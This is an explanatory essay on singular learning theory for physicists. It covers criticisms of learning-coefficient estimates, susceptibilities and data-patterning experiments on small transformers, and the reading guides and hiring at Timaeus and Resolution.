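The input x is drawn from a standard Gaussian. Vaintrob expands f in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal for such inputs, so the loss becomes a sum of squared coefficients, one for each odd mode k. For input weights between −1 and 1, the squared coefficients fall roughly as exp(−π√k), so mode k has little effect on the posterior until n exceeds about exp(π√k). In physical terms, high modes are heavy excitations that stay frozen until the resolution is fine enough.

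This gives a rough estimate of the free energy if the prior makes the network's output of order one and the coefficients vary independently. The prior probability that mode k has a coefficient below 1/√n is then about exp(π√k/2 − ½ log n). Each active mode adds the negative logarithm of this probability to the free energy. At a million data points, ten modes are active and together add about 22 to the free energy. Since λ̂ is the slope of the free energy against log n, each active mode adds ½ to λ̂, so the ten modes give 5. The number of active modes grows as (log n)², so the free energy grows as (log n)³, whereas Watanabe's leading term grows as log n. Vaintrob sampled λ̂ at a range of temperatures and found roughly the quadratic growth he expected, though he warns that sampling at low temperature is delicate.

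He then compared this with a λ of 64. Setting all 128 output weights to zero gives the right function whatever the input weights are, which leaves 128 stiff directions. Reaching 64 would take an astronomical amount of data. But Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that the true λ is much lower, and Vaintrob accepted the correction. Even for Watanabe's network with two tanh units, the same count gives 1, but the correct value is 2/3. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) derives an upper bound on λ for wide networks. With one input, one output and H hidden units, the bound is √(H/2), which is 8 for Vaintrob's network.

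A physicist can get a slightly lower bound on λ by extending the hand calculation for two units. If all the input weights are of order ε^(1/46), the terms of f from the twelfth odd power of x onwards are too small to matter. Each of the first eleven terms needs a cancellation among the output weights. Adding the exponents for the small weights and the cancellations gives 260/46, so λ is at most about 5.65.

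The correction weakens Vaintrob's numerical claim. By the mode count, λ̂ reaches 5.65 at about three million data points, so the count is no longer evidence that λ̂ must stay far below λ at this width. He replied that the basic problem remains, and the same hand calculation supports him. The region that gives the value 5.65 has input weights of order n^(−1/46), which is 0.74 at a million data points and falls to 0.1 only at 10⁴⁶. Halving all the input weights adds 128 log 2 ≈ 89 to the free energy, four times the whole penalty of 22 that the modes give at a million data points. The posterior would therefore not concentrate in that region yet, and λ̂ may well rise past 5.65 before it settles. Watanabe's leading term, 5.65 log n, is 78 at a million data points, more than three times the penalty estimated from the modes.

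Gerraty also objected that the result does not hold for all networks. In a linear network with one input and one output, the loss for a true output of zero is ½(a₁b₁ + … + a_Hb_H)². It has a single mode, and λ is ½ at any width above one, so a wider network need not require more data to reach the limit. Gerraty cited *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) for similar results, including some for ReLU networks. Vaintrob had said that any analytic activation would lead to his conclusion, but he agreed that linear networks have a much lower λ.

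### Nearly singular models

Vaintrob also objects, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, that exact singularities are fragile, because almost any small change to the loss removes them. For example, K = w⁴ + 0.001w² has a positive second derivative at its minimum, so the model is regular and λ = ½. But the quadratic term dominates only when w² is below 0.001, where K is below about 10⁻⁶. With far fewer than a million data points, λ̂ is close to ¼, the value for w⁴.

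The example supports both sides, because the exact λ gives the wrong answer for most realistic datasets but a nearby singularity gives the right one. Vaintrob himself compares singularities to symmetries in condensed-matter physics. Physicists first understood many phase transitions in perfectly symmetric models and then found the same behaviour in materials without the symmetry.

Vaintrob doubts that a suitable nearby singularity always exists. For networks that learn modular addition, he cites a mean-field calculation in which each hidden unit behaves, to first order, like an independent draw from a fixed distribution. The free energy is then proportional to the number of units, with a coefficient given by an integral. There is no reason to expect this coefficient to be rational, but λ must be. In his other example, a weight matrix is approximated by a product of two smaller ones. The singular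 values of such matrices shrink gradually in trained networks, so no clear gap separates those that could be set to zero from the rest. He reports that the singular prediction then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, although he only outlines the calculation.

Hoogland had answered the general objection to taking n to infinity by writing that a few trillion tokens of text are much closer to infinity than to zero, and that physicists have long used finite-size scaling to correct results from infinite systems. Carroll's merging minima show that such corrections can work for a singular loss. However, Watanabe's expansion depends on log n, which is only about 29 for three trillion tokens. It also omits a remainder that can grow with the number of parameters, as the Gaussian model with 100 parameters showed.

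### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse, one of the researchers who compared SGD with Bayesian sampling, objects to the limit of infinite data rather than to the difference between the two methods. He argues that classical learning theory already explains why well-behaved models generalize when data are unlimited. It remains to be explained, in his view, how a network with 500,000 parameters can generalize from 50,000 images when it could also have fitted random labels.

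He also doubts that the posterior concentrates at the most singular points, especially if the loss is not analytic. For example, the loss min(|a|, |b|) is zero on two crossing lines. Its low-loss region is two strips of constant width, so the crossing gains no extra weight. The analytic loss a²b² has a wider valley near the crossing, but the posterior concentrates there very slowly as the data grows. On the square [−1, 1]², without noise, about 58% of the posterior is still more than 0.1 from the crossing at a million data points, and 31% at a trillion.

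Skalse mainly argues that a small λ need not mean a simple function. He considers polynomials of degree four whose five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five parameters, and argues that the more complex solutions have the lower λ. This example does not work, because if the data determine all five coefficients, the sum and product rules for learning coefficients give λ = 5/2 for both x⁴ and the zero function. The multiplicity is 7 for x⁴ and 11 for the zero function, so the next term in Watanabe's formula favours the zero function.

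Murfet was also unsure about the example, but he accepted that one could build a model of the kind Skalse wanted. He replied that λ measures how complex a distribution is to represent in a particular model, and is not meant to be a measure of complexity that all models share. To explain why neural networks generalize, one therefore has to show that simple functions have a small λ in neural networks. Skalse thinks this is probably true, but he also thinks that anyone who assumes it no longer needs singular learning theory to explain generalization. He is more hopeful that the theory can explain phase transitions and grokking.

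Murfet regards it as an empirical question whether an asymptotic formula holds at a given sample size n. The pentagon and hexagon experiment tested this for a network with 18 parameters, a size at which Vaintrob also expects the formula to work.

### Sweeping the temperature

Vaintrob proposes to measure how a network's behaviour changes over a range of temperatures, without assuming that a singularity is responsible. More complex structure becomes worthwhile as the temperature falls, just as it does when the sample size n grows. He illustrates this with a program that conjugates French verbs. A rule for regular verbs is short and applies often, while each irregular verb needs its own entry.

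The variational principle behind the tempered posterior quantifies this. A piece of structure is worth including once nβ times the reduction in loss exceeds its complexity, measured as added divergence from the prior. A rule with complexity 50 that reduces the loss by 0.1 appears at nβ = 500, while an irregular verb with complexity 5 that reduces it by 0.0001 appears at nβ = 50,000. Finding the simplest program for each level of error is computationally intractable in general, but Vaintrob thinks thermal sampling can often give a usable answer for neural networks.

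The training set limits how far the sweep can go. If one mistake adds one unit of loss and there are 10,000 training examples, memorising a single example also lowers the average loss by 0.0001. If it adds similar complexity too, the sampler cannot distinguish a rare but genuine rule from a memorised example. Vaintrob calls this an infrared catastrophe, by analogy with the loss of clear structure at low energies in some physical systems.

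Gietelink Oldenziel, who also helped propose developmental interpretability, replied that information theorists know this trade-off as rate-distortion theory, which they developed for lossy compression. He added that at this level of generality any pattern of phase transitions is possible. The thermodynamic description alone therefore cannot predict which structures a network will acquire or in what order, so researchers have to measure them. Vaintrob thinks much of Timaeus's experimental work is measurement of this kind, including its studies of how a network responds to small changes in its training data. He thinks those results would stand even if no singularity controlled the free energy.

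## What newcomers need for current research, from 2023

One line of current work is a good test of how much a newcomer has to know, because its central quantity comes from the physics of magnets. Researchers at Timaeus measure how a network would respond to a small change in its training data. They first estimated λ̂ for one part of a network at a time, with the other weights held fixed, on different kinds of text. Hoogland explains in *38.2*, an interview with Filan (2024), that the estimate for the parts that continue repeated phrases jumped when the text was mostly computer code. The newer method replaces the switch between kinds of text with an infinitesimal change, so it measures a derivative.

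### From the posterior to a response function

Let q be the training distribution and q′ a second distribution, such as computer code. Mixing in a fraction h of q′ gives (1 − h)q + hq′. The expected loss is an average over the data, so it changes in proportion to h:

L_h(w) = L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL = L′ − L.

Here L and L′ are the expected losses under q and q′. With L_h in place of the training loss, the tempered posterior is

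p_h(w) = φ(w) exp(−nβL(w) − nβhΔL(w)) / Z_h,

and h acts like the strength of an external field. Now take any observable f(w) and differentiate its average at h = 0. The exponential contributes −nβ⟨fΔL⟩, and the change in Z_h contributes nβ⟨f⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Together they give

d⟨f⟩/dh = −nβ Cov(f, ΔL).

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, divide this by nβ and call the result, χ = −Cov(f, ΔL), the susceptibility of f.

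One can therefore predict the response to new data from fluctuations under the old data. This is the static form of the fluctuation-dissipation relation. For a magnet whose energy changes by −HM in a field H, the same steps give d⟨M⟩/dH = β Var(M). *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which applies susceptibilities to networks trained to predict human preferences, cites Kubo's linear response theory for the argument. Newcomers from statistics can skip the magnet and start from their own field's version, the influence function, which measures how extra weight on one training example changes the loss on another. Baker and colleagues point out that the Bayesian form of the influence function is a special case of χ.

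The Gaussian mean gives a quick check. If the training data have mean 0 and variance 1, q′ has mean 1, and nβ = 100 with a flat prior, then ΔL is −w plus a constant. For f = w, the susceptibility is the posterior variance, 0.01, so d⟨w⟩/dh = 100 × 0.01 = 1. This is correct because the mixture has mean h and the posterior moves with it. For the excess loss, f = ½w², the covariance is zero. The posterior still moves, but this observable changes only in proportion to h².

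χ can be positive or negative because f and ΔL are different quantities. Baker and colleagues compare positive values to paramagnetism and negative values to diamagnetism, but the magnet in the formula above is never diamagnetic, because a variance cannot be negative. The piezoelectric effect, in which an electric field makes a crystal expand or contract, is a closer comparison.

The vocabulary can also confuse newcomers. Baker and colleagues call a posterior built from the expected loss "annealed", whereas *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses "quenched" for the same object. Neither word has its spin-glass meaning here, because there is no disorder left to average. Plummer uses "susceptibility" for β times a variance that peaked in his experiments. He presents such response functions as finite-sample counterparts of λ and ν that need no model-specific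 algebra.

### Susceptibilities in a small language model

Baker and colleagues studied a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Theirs has about three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from a large public collection called the Pile.

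Each head has its own observable, the excess loss L(w) − L(w*) when only that head's weights move away from their trained values. The perturbation can be a whole dataset, such as legal opinions, or a single token in its context. The susceptibility to a dataset should equal the average over its tokens, but the researchers had used mixtures with only 10% new data, so they expected the token averages to be 10 times the dataset values. The fitted slope was 9.79, with a correlation of 0.958. This confirms that the estimates are additive, as expected, but it does not test the effect of retraining the network.

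They then sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and made a table for each layer, with one row per token and one column per head. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in such a table.

| Component | Share in first layer | Share in second layer | Main contrast among tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeated phrases and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
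| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeated phrases |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets against various others |

The second component is the main result. Earlier work had used ablation, which switches off parts of a network, to identify an "induction circuit" that continues repeated phrases. If an unusual surname followed a first name earlier in the text, the circuit predicts the surname when the first name comes up again. The second component separates the heads in this circuit from all other heads in each of the four networks that the researchers trained from different starting points. The third component partly matches a group of heads that earlier work had linked to closing brackets.

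The susceptibilities of individual tokens can also be interpreted. For one head in the first layer, the token "to" has a positive susceptibility in ordinary English sentences and a negative one inside typesetting commands. This difference depends on the context as well as the token, so a table of word frequencies could not produce it.

The first component is harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues link it to the division of text into words, but part of it may come from the way they define the observable. To calculate χ for a head, they use one sampler that moves only that head and another that moves every weight. The average of f comes from the first sampler, and the average of ΔL in the second half of the covariance comes from the other. The result is

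χ = −Cov_head(f, ΔL) + ⟨f⟩_head × (⟨ΔL⟩_all − ⟨ΔL⟩_head).

This is the correct derivative of the observable as defined, because the definition includes the probability density that the other weights stay at their trained values. But the second term is large. For a quadratic loss, with ΔL proportional to L, it exceeds the covariance by a factor of half the number of stiff directions outside the head. It is also nearly the product of one number for the head and one for the token. If it dominates, all heads rank the tokens in almost the same order, which is what the first component shows.

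That would affect how to interpret the signs. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average, then take a negative value to mean that the head promotes a token and a positive value to mean that it suppresses it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, report that the raw susceptibilities to repeated phrases are positive for every head, including the heads that predict those phrases. (This is George Wang, who co-wrote *Structural Inference*, not the Wang who wrote the lecture notes on inference.) The second term could account for this, because random changes to all the weights raise the loss most on tokens that the network predicts well. The contrast between heads is therefore safer evidence than the sign for a single head.

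### What the sampler measures

Baker and colleagues connect χ with singular learning theory by noting that nβ times the average of f is the estimate λ̂ for that head. Their settings are far from those of Watanabe's theorem. They sample at nβ = 30, with a spring of strength 300, whereas the theorem's β = 1/log n would make nβ about 72,000 for their roughly one million training sequences.

A physicist can work out what these settings do to a direction of curvature c. The loss pulls with a strength of 30c and the spring with 300, so the direction contributes

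½ × 30c/(30c + 300)

to λ̂. It reaches half of its equipartition value only at c = 10, and softer directions hardly count. The resulting λ̂ may be far below the theoretical λ. The susceptibility is less exposed to this problem, because the covariance formula holds at any temperature and with any spring. It describes the response of the distribution that the sampler explores, whether or not a singularity controls that distribution.

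The high temperature at least reduces the effect of noise in the data. With a million sequences, β is only 0.00003, so the sampler can use the training loss in place of the expected loss.

Sampling error is a more practical worry. Baker and colleagues based each token's susceptibility on four chains of 100 draws. Even with 400 independent draws, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of about 0.05 by chance, and successive draws from a chain are not independent. Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as their main limitation and say the effect of the sampling settings on the results is poorly understood. They found almost no correlation between χ and the effect of ablating a head. This could mean that χ contains new information or that it is mostly noise, but the repeated appearance of the induction circuit is evidence against noise.

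The calculations took 16 graphics processors about 50 hours each. For networks of 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, Baker and colleagues report costs of about $2,000 and $5,000 to analyse every head at one point in training. They do not expect PCA alone to reveal much in larger models. A physicist will probably find the sampling and data analysis harder than the derivation, which takes half a page.

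### Working backwards to the training data

The same calculation can be inverted. Suppose a vector dh describes small changes to the weights of many training examples, and dμ describes the resulting changes in the averages of many observables. Then dμ = χ dh up to a constant factor, where χ is now a matrix. Wang and Murfet solve for the dh that produces a desired dμ. Usually many solutions exist, and the pseudoinverse of χ gives the smallest. Wang and Murfet compare this method with coherent control, in which physicists find the modes of a molecule with weak laser light and then drive the same modes with strong pulses.

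Inverse problems of this kind are sensitive to noise because the pseudoinverse divides each mode by its strength, which greatly amplifies errors in the weakest modes. Wang and Murfet's first experiment avoids this by using a single mode, the second component from the earlier study.

They retrained the three-million-parameter network four times with each of four weightings. Tokens with strongly negative values on the second component, mostly in repeated phrases, counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual in the loss. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented the induction circuit from forming, and weights of 2 and 4 made it form earlier. Networks with normal weights typically had one induction head, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

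The second component's share of the variation fell from 2.96% with normal weights to 0.98% with a weight of 0. With a weight of 4 it was 2.16%, lower than normal, although the circuit was stronger. Each figure comes from a single network, but they suggest that the share can be used to detect a missing circuit and is a poor measure of a circuit's strength.

The experiment confirms that the component picks out data that matter for the circuit. But one would expect a network to fail to learn a pattern that no longer counts towards its loss. A simple rule that selects repeated pairs of tokens might have worked as well, but all four weightings relied on the component. The rule would have required much less computation. Computing the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes through the network, some 500 times as many as training it once.

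### Choosing between two algorithms

In the second, more ambitious experiment, small transformers learned to judge whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is properly nested, a task taken from earlier work by Li and colleagues. The training data leave out strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not properly nested. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which method it uses, because a network that compares counts accepts them and one that checks the nesting rejects them.

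Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibility of λ̂ to 1,024 training strings in 30 networks. They looked for strings whose susceptibilities differed greatly between networks that check nesting and networks that count. "Almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, had high susceptibilities in the nesting networks. Adding more of them should therefore raise λ̂ for nesting and make counting more likely. Adding more "almost equal" strings, in which the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two, should have the opposite effect.

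They then trained 100 new networks on each of three datasets and tested them on the omitted strings. An accuracy near 1 means a network checks nesting.

| Training data | Average accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| Extra almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

The shifts were large and in the predicted directions. With extra almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. Both algorithms give the same answer on every added string, so the new data changed how the networks generalised without directly favouring either algorithm.

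The proposed mechanism has weaker support. Wang and Murfet checked λ̂ in 15 of the original networks. On the almost-nested data, it rose for nesting and hardly changed for counting, as they had predicted. On the almost-equal data, it should have risen for counting, but it fell for both algorithms, and more for nesting. They suggest that the changes to the training data were too large for a first-order formula. Almost-nested strings made up 18% of the new training set, and almost-equal strings more than a third. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes estimating the response at a nonzero h, which would show how quickly the linear prediction fails.

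There is a further possible reason. χ is not the derivative of λ̂, because λ̂ for the new data uses the new loss, which changes the observable too. Differentiating nβ⟨L_h − L_h(w*)⟩ gives two terms:

dλ̂/dh = nβ⟨ΔL − ΔL(w*)⟩ − (nβ)² Cov(L, ΔL).

The susceptibility gives only the second term. Suppose the same mistakes incur a higher loss on the new data than on the old, so that ΔL = cL near the optimum, with L measured from its minimum. Multiplying a loss by a constant does not change λ. Accordingly, nβL has a Gamma distribution with mean and variance λ, so the two terms, cλ and −cλ, cancel. The susceptibility is still −cλ/(nβ)². Baker and colleagues note that the link to λ̂ requires an observable that changes with h, but Wang and Murfet interpret χ directly as the effect of a string on λ̂.

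### Where Watanabe's theorems come in

A physicist can derive and run everything in the study of the language model and the induction experiment without using a theorem about singularities. The covariance formula and the sum over tokens follow from the definition of the posterior alone, and PCA and the pseudoinverse are linear algebra.

Wang and Murfet use Watanabe's free energy formula to choose the target in the parentheses experiment. The nesting and counting algorithms both reach zero training loss, so the one with the smaller λ has the lower free energy under the formula. Wang and Murfet therefore try to raise λ̂ for the algorithm they don't want.

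Even here, a physicist could aim at the odds directly. Restrict the partition function to the region of one algorithm and differentiate its free energy:

dF/dh = nβ⟨ΔL⟩.

This is first-order perturbation theory. A training string lowers the odds of the region where it has the higher average loss under sampling. The calculation requires no learning coefficient, and estimating averages takes fewer samples than estimating covariances. It cannot explain why one region had the lower free energy to begin with. Explaining that requires Watanabe's formula or a measurement of the free energy itself. Nobody has tested whether this simpler score would choose the same strings.

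Neither calculation covers the training process. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that they assume SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours. Their retraining results fit that assumption, but the added strings might also have changed the path of training in a way unrelated to free energy.

### Guides, talks and courses

Physics is one of three accepted backgrounds for the theoretical track of Timaeus's reading guide, *Learn about SLT*. The others are mathematics, especially algebraic geometry, and statistical learning theory. The applied track is for readers with a background in machine learning, who can begin with estimates of λ̂ and example notebooks.

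The guide lists no physics textbook. It starts theory students with Carroll's posts and a set of pen-and-paper exercises, which the guide treats as essential for anyone serious. It then describes two books by Watanabe. The 2009 monograph contains the full proofs and four chapters of quick background in subjects such as algebraic geometry and empirical processes. The guide says it is not easy. The 2018 textbook uses some technical results from the monograph without proof and works through most of the remaining proofs. A physicist who wants to learn the structure of the argument before its hardest lemmas could start with the 2018 book.

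Both tracks begin with the same introductory dialogue. Its author, who had a mathematical background, gave up on explanations that used physics as motivation. A plain Bayesian example with one parameter helped more. In that example, the best setting has a very low prior probability and so dominates the posterior only after a lot of data. The author had also heard about the learning coefficient many times before learning that it measures volume, which made much of the theory clear. This is good evidence that physics can put off people who don't already know it, but weak evidence about physicists, who would recognise the volume as a density of states.

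Hoogland (2025) makes the opposite choice in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk for an AI safety audience. The talk begins with a steam boiler that exploded at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people. Engineers had improved steam engines by trial and error, and a theory of heat came only later. Hoogland argues that AI is at a similar stage. In his account, singular learning theory adds complexity to loss, as thermodynamics added entropy to energy. He compares measuring susceptibilities to striking a piece of metal and listening to the sound, and designing training data to designing new materials.

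This works well as motivation and gives a physicist an overview of the research programme, but it is less reliable as a guide to what will succeed. Hoogland hopes that first- and second-order terms will be enough to predict behaviour on new kinds of data, as they often are in physics, but they are not enough near a phase transition. Suppose two regions share the posterior equally and their average ΔL differs by 0.01, with nβ = 10,000. A change of h = 0.05 then alters the log odds by 5, from even to about 150 to 1, which a linear approximation cannot capture. A Taylor expansion has the shortest range near the transitions of most interest in developmental interpretability.

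Timaeus has moved away from some of the physics vocabulary. In its first progress report, in early 2024, it explained that the changes it had found in small transformers were consistent with phase transitions in the Bayesian sense but did not necessarily happen quickly, as measured in training steps. It therefore adopted the term "developmental stages" from biology.

Teaching aimed at physics students is rare. The clearest example is *Singular learning theory and statistical inference*, a project supervised by Lazaroiu at a Romanian physics institute. Its outline covers Bayesian learning, then Watanabe's free energy and its expansion, and then renormalization group flow, random processes for sampling and numerical studies. The background reading includes several books on catastrophe theory, which classifies how the minima of smooth functions merge and disappear. Students must also know the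 mathematical theory of neural networks. The project page lists one student and no results, so it doesn't show how well this route works.

This evidence consists of guides and anecdotes. There appears to be no published comparison of newcomers who started from physics with those who started from algebraic geometry or machine learning, and no detailed first-hand account by a physicist who entered the field through free energy and temperature.

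### What employers have asked for

Job advertisements give some indirect evidence of what newcomers need. For positions starting in April 2025, Timaeus accepted degrees in physics, mathematics, computer science or machine learning and did not require in-depth knowledge of singular learning theory. Research scientists needed a strong mathematical background and a deep understanding of machine learning, and would run experiments on models with hundreds to billions of parameters. Applicants took one or two paid four-hour tests that simulated the work. Hoogland had told Filan a few months earlier that Murfet and his students concentrated on the theory, and Timaeus on experiments and applications. For most of these jobs, a physicist who couldn't program would have had more to learn than one who didn't know algebraic geometry.

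Things have since become harder for beginners. In 2026 Murfet, Hoogland and other Timaeus researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found Resolution, a non-profit that aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. (Irving writes in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the name refers partly to resolution of singularities.) Resolution does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship, and it acknowledges that this may reduce opportunities for them.

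It also plans to automate much of the research, with AI models doing informal mathematics and running experiments while experienced people choose the questions. If that works, skill at long calculations will matter less to a newcomer than noticing when a calculation is wrong for the question. Checks such as setting ΔL = cL, or comparing the strength of the spring with the curvature of the loss, are routine for a physicist and need no algebraic geometry.
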